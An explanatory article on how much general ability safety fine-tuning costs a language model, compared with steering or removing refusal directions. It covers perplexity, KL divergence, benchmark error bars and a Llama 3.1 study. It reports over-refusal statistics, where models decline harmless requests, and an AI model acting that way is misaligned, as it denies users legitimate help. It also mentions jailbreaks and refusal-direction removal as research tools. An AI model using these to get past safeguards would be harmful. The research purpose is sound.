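# What safety fine-tuning costs a language model in general ability, and whether directional interventions cost less

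## What safety training changes and what counts as its cost

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers use it because a model trained on much of the internet can explain how to do many dangerous things, and often will when asked. The training alters the same weights (the billions of adjustable numbers in the network) that the model uses for mathematics, code and ordinary prose, so it can also make the model worse at harmless tasks. This loss is called the capability cost. Some researchers hope to avoid it by changing a model only along one or a few internal directions, which is a much narrower change than fine-tuning makes. Experiments have to measure whether the narrower change reduces ability less for the same gain in safety.

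### From raw text to a chat model

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a chat model into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. In the last stage, safety fine-tuning, the model has to learn to consider a request's verb and noun together. It should refuse "Design a bomb" but answer "Design a cycle" and "Provide the history of bombs".

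In practice, these stages overlap. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually well documented. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material for mathematics, code and general knowledge, then on 50 or 100 billion more so the model can handle longer texts. The training that follows these stages is small by comparison. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe, lists 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs, with the safety data mixed in with chat logs and maths problems. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplies about 11,000 of the examples and 2,200 of the pairs.

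This later training is small, but it changes behaviour a great deal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. The rate was 3.0% after the supervised stage of the Instruct branch and 3.9% in the final Instruct model, after preference training and reinforcement learning.

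Most experiments on capability loss start with a model that has already had safety training. Developers usually release the finished chat model, and a version that follows instructions but was not trained on safety data may not exist. Finished models already refuse most plainly harmful requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave eight open models 200 such requests in English. Three models gave no harmful answers, and the worst, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, gave harmful answers 13% of the time.

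Another round of refusal training therefore has little to improve on plain requests, so researchers look for cases where models still give harmful answers. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, used jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals, and reduced the average harmfulness score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.65 to 0.05. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, chose reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, because training in reasoning had weakened their refusals. A Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of test prompts, while s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on it, gave them to 60.4%. Both experiments measure how much general ability a model loses in additional safety training, but neither can show how much it lost in the first round.

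### Two ways to train a refusal

Supervised safety fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a given target response. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, 𝒟 for the training set, x for a request and y for the target response. The term π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the whole response, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and 𝔼 is the average over the training set. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same loss for reasoning models, with y covering both the chain of thought and the final answer. The loss depends on the whole target text, including its length and phrasing as well as the fact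 that it is a refusal.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

The average is now over pairs of responses. Δ_w is the log-probability that the model in training gives to the preferred response in a pair, minus the log-probability that a reference model gives to it. Δ_l is the same difference for the rejected response. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to the reference.

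At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so Δ_w and Δ_l are both zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, the value Pan and colleagues used, and training raises the log-probability of a refusal by 5 and lowers that of a harmful answer by 15. Then β(Δ_w − Δ_l) is 0.1 × (5 + 15), or 2, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13. Pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little to further training. The loss depends only on the difference between Δ_w and Δ_l, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less probable.

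The formula comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that fits a separate reward model to people's choices between responses, then trains the language model to produce responses with high reward while staying close to the starting model. For any reward r, the best model under that objective has a known form. Solving it for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels when two responses to the same request are compared, so the separate reward model is no longer needed.

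LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA in place of W. It works with either loss and adjusts far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning.

The difference between the kinds of data is easiest to see with a single request. One from SafeChain, a safety dataset for reasoning models, asks for classified details of the FBI's ongoing investigations. It would take these forms:

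| Kind of training data | Text that becomes more probable | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, short reasoning (DirectRefusal) | The fixed thought "I should not answer this question!", then a brief refusal | None |
| Supervised, long reasoning (SafeChain) | Several paragraphs on who might ask, the law and the possible harm, then a refusal | None |
| Supervised, label only | A verdict that the request is unsafe | None |
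| Preference pair (DPO) | A refusal | An answer that complies |

Huang and colleagues built DirectRefusal and compared it with SafeChain. Pan and colleagues describe their supervised data as refusals in the main text but as safe or unsafe labels in an appendix. The difference matters because a model trained on labels never sees a refusal written out. Their preference data also reverses the usual preference for harmless requests, so that the helpful answer is preferred and the refusal rejected. This guards against over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests.

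### Activations and directions

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so each activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. If the activations for texts that show a behaviour are mostly separate from those for texts that lack it, the arrow from one group to the other is a direction for that behaviour. The refusal direction is the one along which harmful requests that a model refuses differ most from harmless ones.

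Some evidence suggests that safety training works through few such directions. Jain and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language and checked the results against Llama models. In their experiments, safety training changed the weights only slightly, and the change acted mainly on unsafe inputs, grouping them into a cluster separate from the safe ones. Pan and colleagues measured how activations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shifted during training. Under SFT, a single direction described the shift in each of the first ten layers by every threshold they tried, but later layers needed more directions, with a peak around the twentieth layer. The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and smaller ones tracked features such as role-play and hypothetical framing.

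If the shift is that simple, it is reasonable to hope that a simple edit might reproduce it and leave the rest of the model alone, but the inference is weak. Pan and colleagues measured the shift at the first token of the response, on requests from the safety training set. A simple shift there doesn't limit what the same weight changes do halfway through a long calculation.

Directional interventions can either add a direction to a model's activations or remove it. Take a toy activation of two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction v = (1, 0). Adding twice v gives (5, 4). Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not the request is harmful, and someone has to choose that amount. Removing v gives (0, 4). The operation x − (v·x)v deletes everything the activation x has along v, so the first number becomes zero whatever it was before. Pan and colleagues write suppression as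 x − αv, which subtracts a fixed amount α and so is addition with the sign reversed. Adding the refusal direction while a model runs is a form of steering meant to make the model safer. Removing that direction makes the model less safe, but it is relevant here because it tests whether a model can lose refusal and keep its general ability.

Restricting training, unlike steering, acts on the model's weights. Each training step is a vector in a space with one dimension for every weight. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate a few directions along which a model's losses on general tasks change fastest, then remove the part of each safety step that lies along them. Training can still move the weights in all other directions, whereas steering confines the entire change to one direction.

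### The cost and its names

The idea that making a model safer reduces its general ability was first called the "alignment tax". Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for such a tax in a very mild intervention, a long prompt of fourteen exemplary conversations between a person and an assistant. On Python programming problems, the prompt worsened the performance of small models and improved that of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it slightly worsened performance at every model size. The prompt improved the models' scores on questions about harm, although it contained no refusals.

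Three months later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found such a tax when they trained GPT-3 with RLHF. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter result to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and it produced about a quarter less toxic output when the prompt asked for respect. But the training also lowered scores on reading comprehension, on a common-sense test called HellaSwag and on translation from French. Mixing in some pretraining updates recovered much of the loss, though not all of it. The concern was partly commercial: "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

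Refusal was only a small part of either project. In March 2025, Huang and colleagues introduced the narrower term "safety tax" for the reasoning accuracy that a model loses when it learns to refuse. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the term its own heading in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* and treated it as the same thing as the alignment tax.

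Under either name, the basic measure is a subtraction:

$$\text{capability cost} = \text{score before the safety intervention} - \text{score after it}$$

For a measure on which lower is better, such as perplexity (how poorly a model predicts a given text), the subtraction is reversed. A negative cost means that the model improved. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any improvement as zero, which can make an average over several tests misleading. A model that gains three points on one test and loses three on another has an average cost of zero by plain subtraction, but 1.5 points if improvements count as zero.

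The choice of baseline matters more. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, s1.1-32B scored 58.6% before refusal training on DirectRefusal and 35.4% after it, a loss of about 23 points. Its share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. The Qwen chat model it was built from, before reasoning training, scored 40.4% and gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time. Measured from that model, the loss is 5 points. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of refusal training alone, while the second measures the combined effect of reasoning training and refusal training.

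### What a lower score can mean

A model's score can fall because it has lost an ability or because its style of answering has changed. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their trained model hedged on simple questions that had one fairly clear answer, and suspected that their raters had rewarded humility. A test that requires a definite answer would count this hedging as a lack of knowledge. Askell and colleagues found that formatting details changed Lambada scores much more than the prompt, which was the intervention under study. A change in answering style could also explain part of the drop after DirectRefusal. A model trained to cut its reasoning to one sentence before a refusal may do the same before a physics problem, and fail a question that it could still solve with longer reasoning.

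A model may also refuse a test question, which is then marked wrong. GPT-OSS-20B gave no harmful answers to the 200 English requests that Neuwinger and colleagues used, but it refused 31.8% of harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones. Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 0.5% and refused only 3.5% of the harmless requests. Human reviewers accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so the true rates of over-refusal are probably lower, but the gap between two similarly safe models is too large for labelling errors to explain. Such refusals are more likely on chemistry or biology questions than on arithmetic.

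These explanations call for different remedies, and an average score doesn't show which one applies. Xie and colleagues found that ten training examples were enough to restore effective refusals in a reasoning model, which hints that learning to refuse need not change a model much. They suggest that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. If so, when a thousand examples produce a large drop in accuracy, the form of those examples is a more likely cause than refusal itself. Counting the refusals among a model's wrong answers and asking it the same questions in another format would show how much of a measured drop in accuracy is lost ability.

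## Measuring the cost with perplexity and with test scores

Researchers measure the loss of general ability in two main ways. They calculate how well a model predicts each token of ordinary text, or they ask it test questions and count the correct answers. Measuring prediction takes little compute and detects very small changes, but some of those changes have nothing to do with ability. Test scores are closer to what users care about, but it takes many questions to tell a loss of a few points from chance.

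### From token probabilities to perplexity

The probability of a whole answer, which the SFT loss uses, shrinks with every added token, so it can't be used to compare a long answer with a short one. Taking the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, and dividing by the number of tokens, N, gives an average. With the sign reversed, that average is the loss per token, and perplexity is its exponential:

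$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here x is the request, y_t is the token at position t of the answer, and y_{<t} is the part of the answer before it. A model that gave every token in the answer a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each position. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which a model would have if it gave every token in the answer a probability of 1.

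Suppose the request is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer has four tokens, "The capital is Paris".

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "The" | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "capital" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "is" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Average loss per token | 0.429 | 0.602 |
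| Perplexity | 1.54 | 1.83 |

The trained model is less likely to begin with "The", perhaps because it is now more likely to answer with the single word "Paris". Given the first three words, it assigns "Paris" the same probability as before. Perplexity rose by 19% because one of the four probabilities halved.

Some papers report perplexity and others report the loss itself. To convert a change from one to the other, take the logarithm of the ratio:

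$$\text{loss after} - \text{loss before} = \log\frac{\text{PPL after}}{\text{PPL before}}$$

In the example this is log(1.83/1.54), or about 0.17 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. It depends only on the ratio of the two perplexities, so a rise from 2 to 2.2 and a rise from 10 to 11 are both 0.095 nats.

The formula leaves out the tokens of the request because the user writes them, and how well a model predicts them is a poor measure of its answers' quality. Including a long request in the average would also make a change in a short answer look smaller. If the question about France came with 96 tokens of context and the average covered all 100 tokens, the same rise would be only 0.007 nats. Instruction tuning also usually computes its loss on the output alone, as *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes, so the measurement matches the training.

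### How the choice of text changes the result

The same model can have very different perplexities on different texts. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, measured loss on three kinds of text. Converted to perplexity, their results for two unmodified chat models are:

| Text | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Gemma 7B IT |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, a large collection of mostly web text | 10.5 | 393 |
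| Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers | 6.8 | 10.3 |
| The model's own answers to Alpaca instructions | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Gemma can score 393 and still write coherent text. Chat models learn to work inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Arditi and colleagues left the template out for the Pile because web pages are not conversations, and they note that some chat models behave poorly without it. For Alpaca, they used each model's own template. A researcher who used the template before training and left it out afterwards could measure a large apparent loss of ability even if training had not changed the model.

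The original model's perplexity on its own answers is close to 1 because it chose the most probable token at every step. These answers provide a sensitive test of whether an intervention has changed the model's behaviour. But they include the original model's mistakes, so a trained model that corrects one will have a higher perplexity on that answer.

Researchers at Stanford built the Alpaca dataset in 2023 by having OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3, write the instructions and the answers. Perplexity on Alpaca therefore depends on how closely a model's style matches that of one older model, whose answers are mostly short and plain. A newer model that opens its answers with a friendly sentence and then gives a detailed list assigns Alpaca's answers a lower probability, even if its own answers are better.

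Perplexity also depends on how the loss is averaged. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 nats, and another has two tokens with an average loss of 3 nats. Averaging over all 102 tokens gives most of the weight to the long answer, so the loss is 0.55 nats and the perplexity 1.73. If each answer counts equally, the loss is 1.75 nats and the perplexity 5.75.

Model families also split text into tokens differently. If one model splits a sentence into eight tokens and another splits it into ten, and both have a total loss of 12 nats, their perplexities are 4.5 and 3.3, although they give the sentence the same probability. Equal losses on different datasets don't mean the same thing either. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models on four datasets from businesses and found that the number of tokens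 in the training data explained about 60% of the variation in final loss, while the loss before training explained 1–2%. They therefore compare each model's improvement over its own starting point, and capability cost should be measured the same way.

### When perplexity and ability part ways

In the example about France, perplexity rose even though the model still gave the correct capital. Perplexity can also fall when training damages a model's knowledge. Suppose a different round of training makes the model write more like the reference answers, so that "The", "capital" and "is" now have probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95. The same training lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.45 and raises that of "Lyon" to 0.50. Perplexity falls from 1.54 to 1.30, an apparent improvement, because three of the four tokens carry the style of the answer and only one carries the fact. But a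 model that picks the most probable token will now give the wrong city.

Something similar can happen in real training. When Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on text from Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama's loss fell on Alpaca but rose on the Pile and on Llama's own answers. They suspect that Mistral's answers resemble Alpaca's. Perplexity could therefore fall after safety training just because the training data came from a model whose style resembles the test text.

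Perplexity also combines accuracy with confidence. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence c, and is right a share a of the time. Its loss is

$$-a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c)$$

A model that is right 80% of the time and always 99% confident has a loss of 0.93 nats, while one that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a loss of 0.61. The less accurate model has the better perplexity because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. If safety training makes a model more or less confident, its perplexity will change even where its answers stay the same.

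Perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer, so it can hide a serious error in a long one. Suppose a 1,000-token solution to a maths problem depends on one digit. If the probability of that digit falls from 0.9 to 0.09, the model will probably get the problem wrong, but perplexity over the whole solution rises by only 0.23%. Veličković and colleagues prove a related result for a wide class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If such a model can correctly and confidently copy a string of bits of any length, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity.

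How much this matters in practice depends on which models are being compared. In pretraining, perplexity seems to be a good guide. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that pretrained models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when it's hard to know in advance what those capabilities will be. But Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, found that perplexity did worse than chance when they compared 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model. For every pair of variants, they tried to predict which would do better after fine-tuning. Perplexity picked the right one in only 33–38% of pairs, depending on the task, while scores on a few question-answering tests before fine-tuning did so in 70–77%. Some of the variants had learned to fill in missing passages, which next-token perplexity doesn't measure,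 and this may explain part of the result.

O'Neill and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, lower loss on held-out examples correlated with better answers, as rated by an automated judge, when the model, dataset and training recipe were fixed. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that ranking the models by loss exactly matched the judge's ranking. The relation did not hold across model families. This supports using loss to choose between two runs of one method, but gives little support for using it to rank SFT against DPO, where the method itself changes.

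Compression, which makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely or deleting some of them, is another way to damage a model slightly and test which measures detect the damage. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found a correlation between perplexity and accuracy of 0.77 on the common-sense test HellaSwag, but only 0.20 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. A multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks first, so if every option becomes less probable by the same factor, perplexity rises but the score doesn't change. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked compressed models correctly on classifying financial texts but incorrectly on answering questions about numbers. One compression method, Wanda, kept much of the first ability but lost most of the second, a difference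 that a single perplexity figure could not show.

Unlike compression, refusal training teaches a model a new style, so perplexity is probably a worse guide to ability after refusal training than these correlations suggest. A large rise in perplexity on several kinds of text is still a useful warning, because it is hard to explain by style alone.

### Distance from the original model

A related measure does without reference answers and compares the trained model directly with the original. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's probabilities, P, and the trained model's, Q, is

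$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{k} P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

where k runs over every possible next token. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. If the original model begins its answer with "The" or "Paris" with equal probability, and the trained model does so with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, the divergence is 0.5 log 2 + 0.5 log(2/3), or 0.14 nats. With P and Q swapped it is 0.13, so a paper has to state which way round it measured.

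KL divergence is closely tied to perplexity. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses the standard identity that a model's expected loss on a text source equals the source's entropy (its unpredictability) plus the KL divergence from the source to the model. If the source is the original model, training doesn't change its entropy, so the entire rise in loss on its sampled answers is KL divergence. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), a study of compression, does the reverse, computing the original model's perplexity on the compressed model's answers.

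Arditi and colleagues used KL divergence to check interventions on refusal for side effects. They ran each model on 32 harmless instructions, with and without a candidate intervention, and compared the probabilities for the first token of the answer. They accepted only candidates whose average divergence was below 0.1 nats. This is a strict test of how the answer begins, but it doesn't cover the rest.

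There is also evidence that a fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets of its earlier abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) found this under both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When a model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning, it forgot no more than that model had. Forgetting seemed to depend more on what the model learned to write than on the training algorithm.

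The perplexity of the training data, measured before training, would then be an early sign of the cost. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that models lost more on other tasks when they were trained on answers to which they had assigned low probability. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained over a thousand models and found larger gains from data with lower perplexity. The perplexity of safety data varies widely. For one small Qwen model, *ThinkSafe* reports a perplexity of 1.55 on safety examples the model wrote itself and 7.35 on examples from a stronger model, a gap of about 1.6 nats per token.

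KL divergence has the same weakness as perplexity on the model's own answers, because it counts every change, good or bad. In the example with "The" and "Paris", it counts a shift between the two openings even though both lead to the right city. Safety training is meant to change how a model responds to harmful requests, so only divergence on harmless requests can count as a side effect.

### Test scores

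Four tests appear again and again in work on capability cost:

| Test | What the model does | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | Answers multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Share of correct options |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Solves word problems at the level of primary school | Share of correct final numbers |
| HumanEval (code) | Writes 164 short Python functions | Share that pass when run |
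| IFEval (instruction following) | Obeys rules such as a minimum length or a banned word | Share of rules that a program finds obeyed |

A refusal can affect some of these scores but not others. On multiple-choice tests, many researchers don't have the model write an answer. They take the option to which it gives the highest probability, so a model that would have refused the question still gets a score. On GSM8K, the model writes out a solution and a program searches the text for the final number. A refusal counts as wrong because it contains no number, and a correct answer also counts as wrong if the program doesn't recognise its form.

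Suppose a model can solve 80 out of 100 chemistry problems. After safety training, it refuses eight of those 80 and answers another five correctly but in a format the grader doesn't recognize. Its score drops from 80 to 67, although it knows as much chemistry as before.

The form of the prompt can affect test scores as much as the training does. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe et al., 2026) compares pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K. Without worked examples in the prompt, the tuned models did worse, by as much as 32.67% for Llama 3 70B. With a few examples, they matched or beat the pretrained models. A researcher who tested only one kind of prompt could therefore report either a large loss from tuning or no loss.

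Needless refusals make a model less useful, but standard tests also miss many of them because few of their questions look dangerous. A model might, for example, refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained three chat models to refuse harmful requests with DPO. On average, the success rate of one well-known jailbreak fell from 41.1% to 2.7%, and the score on GSM8K hardly changed, from 78.8% to 79.0%. But over-refusal rose from 20.5% to 27.7% on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts worded to resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench also measures over-refusal, and Pan and colleagues kept 480 of its harmless prompts out of training to use as a test.

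### How many questions are enough

A test is a sample of all the questions that someone could have asked, so a score has a margin of error. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the score will be within two standard errors (more exactly, 1.96) of the model's true rate. For a model that gets half the questions right, where the error is largest, the formula gives these figures in percentage points:

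| Questions | Standard error | 95% margin for one score | 95% margin for the difference between two independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | ±13.9 | ±19.6 |
| 164 (HumanEval) | 3.9 | ±7.7 | ±10.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 | ±4.4 |

With 50 questions, a fall of ten points could easily be chance. Finding "no significant loss" on such a test is equally weak evidence, because the real loss could be nearly twenty points. To support a claim that an intervention causes no loss, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest loss they would ignore and then show that the true loss is smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such bounds in advance.

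The last column of the table is too pessimistic when both models answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for both models, and that part of the variation cancels if researchers compare them question by question. Suppose that after safety training a model fails 50 of 1,000 questions it used to pass, and passes 30 it used to fail. Its score falls by two points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the margin is ±1.7 points and the loss is probably real. Researchers couldn't have determined this from the two overall scores alone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired comparison where practical.

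A test score can stay the same because no answers changed, or because 100 got worse and 100 got better. Counting the changed answers also distinguishes these cases, so *Prune, Don't Merge* reports how many answers got worse and how many got better for each compressed model.

A model's answers also vary between attempts when it chooses tokens at random. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this part of the error. For HumanEval, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at 4% with one answer per question and 1–2% with averaging. Published error bars often leave out some of these sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small.

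### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose one method of safety training lowers a model's maths score by four points and another lowers it by one. This difference favours the second method only if the two experiments were similar enough to compare.

Both methods should start from the same model, be tested with the same prompts and scoring program, and use the same safety data as far as possible. DPO, unlike SFT, also needs a rejected answer for each request, but the requests and preferred answers can be the same for both. Otherwise, a difference in style between the datasets may look like a difference between the methods. Guan and colleagues come close to this standard in their main comparison, which applies DPO and three kinds of steering to the same three starting models, using the same number of examples from one safety dataset.

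Using identical training settings can make a comparison less fair. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was about 33 times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. At a shared rate, at least one of the two would do badly because the rate didn't suit it. Each method needs to be tuned separately, with a similar amount of effort.

The two methods should also reach the same level of safety. Suppose the method that lowers capability by four points leaves an attack success rate of 5%, and the one that lowers it by one point leaves 30%. The first method, stopped earlier at 30%, might have lowered capability by only half a point. To find out, researchers can run each method at several strengths, plot capability against attack success rate, and compare the curves where the rates are equal. Most experiments report one strength per method.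 Even Guan and colleagues, who match the models and the data, compare methods at very different levels of safety.

Comparing methods at equal safety requires measuring safety well, and a loss of ability can distort that measurement. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with single letters or words too. Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Training on Alpaca instead avoided this problem, but Llama Guard and a second judge that checked for refusals still gave conflicting results about how training had affected safety. Two methods can be called equally safe only if the same judge has assessed both on the same prompts,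 and someone should also read a sample of the answers.

Finally, the training itself needs repeating, because two runs with the same data and settings can produce different models when the order of the examples or other random choices differ. Guan and colleagues trained with three random seeds when they used 100 or 200 pairs of answers, but only once at each larger size. Three runs give a rough idea of the spread. With one run per method, a difference of a point or two could come from the random seed, even if the test has thousands of questions.

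## Perplexity evidence from one Llama model

Pan and colleagues compared fine-tuning with directional interventions on one measure of general ability, perplexity on Alpaca, counting only the response tokens. The comparison is in an appendix to their study of what safety training changes inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It covers the original model, a model after SFT, a model after DPO, and three versions of the SFT model with directions removed. The DPO model had the highest perplexity, while the three versions with directions removed stayed near the original. This is limited evidence that narrow changes preserve ability, because the interventions made the model less safe and the SFT and DPO runs may have trained the model on quite different tasks.

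### The two training runs

Both runs used 1,300 harmful samples and 1,300 harmless ones. The harmful requests came from the public collections StrongREJECT and AdvBench, and the harmless ones from OR-Bench. Pan and colleagues disguised between 10 and 160 of the StrongREJECT requests with eight kinds of jailbreak, then filled the rest of the harmful set with undisguised harmful requests. At the largest setting, 1,280 of the 1,300 harmful samples were disguised.

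The training was light, with each run making one pass through the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 24. Each run updated all the weights. If 24 was the total across the six processors, each run made about 108 updates. DPO used a β of 0.1.

Llama 3.1 405B generated the refusals for DPO, and Hermes 3 70B, a model with weaker safety training, generated the compliant answers. DPO therefore pushed the model being trained towards Hermes's way of answering harmless prompts.

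The shared learning rate may have suited one method better than the other. Pan and colleagues observed that the model learned to handle the jailbreaks more slowly with DPO than with SFT.

### The safety residual space

The directions in the table come from what Pan and colleagues call the safety residual space. For each training prompt, take the activation x at some layer of the original model and the activation x′ at the same layer after training. The difference between them is the shift that training caused. A linear map M, fitted across all the prompts, approximates that shift:

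$$x' - x \approx Mx$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, M is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Its singular value decomposition gives a set of perpendicular directions, called singular vectors, each with a singular value σ that measures how strongly M acts along that direction. The singular vectors with the largest σ span the safety residual space.

Suppose activations had only three numbers and training shifted (a, b, c) by (3a, 2b, c). The singular vectors would be the three axes, with singular values of 3, 2 and 1. To count how many directions matter, Pan and colleagues use the effective rank:

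$$k=\min\left\{r:\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}\ge\tau\right\}$$

The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that together account for at least a share τ of the squared singular values. In the example, the first direction accounts for 9/14, or 64%, and the first two for 13/14, or 93%, so the effective rank is 2 when τ is 0.7. Pan and colleagues chose 0.7 so they would have fewer than ten directions to examine at any layer.

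Each direction is named by its layer and its place in the order. L25-C1, called the dominant direction, is the first component at layer 25, and L14-C6 is the sixth at layer 14. The dominant direction predicts the trained model's output well. Used as a simple classifier, it was right on 99.7% of OR-Bench prompts and on 80.6% of prompts from the jailbreak it handled worst. The decomposition uses no labels, but it did nearly as well as a probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples, which scored 99.4% and 85.6% on the same two sets.

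Pan and colleagues also offer a proof that every direction in the space encourages safe output, but the proof fails. They argue that if a direction did nothing useful, removing it would leave the training objective unchanged, which would contradict their assumption that training had converged. There is no contradiction, because a fully trained model can keep a useless direction when removing it brings no improvement. For example, if the objective depends only on the first of two numbers and is best when that number is 5, then (5, 0) and (5, 7) are equally good, and training can stop at either. One light pass through 2,600 examples is also weak evidence that training converged.

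The safety residual space therefore describes everything that training shifted on these prompts, which may include changes in tone or format unrelated to safety. Removing one of its directions could also remove some of those changes.

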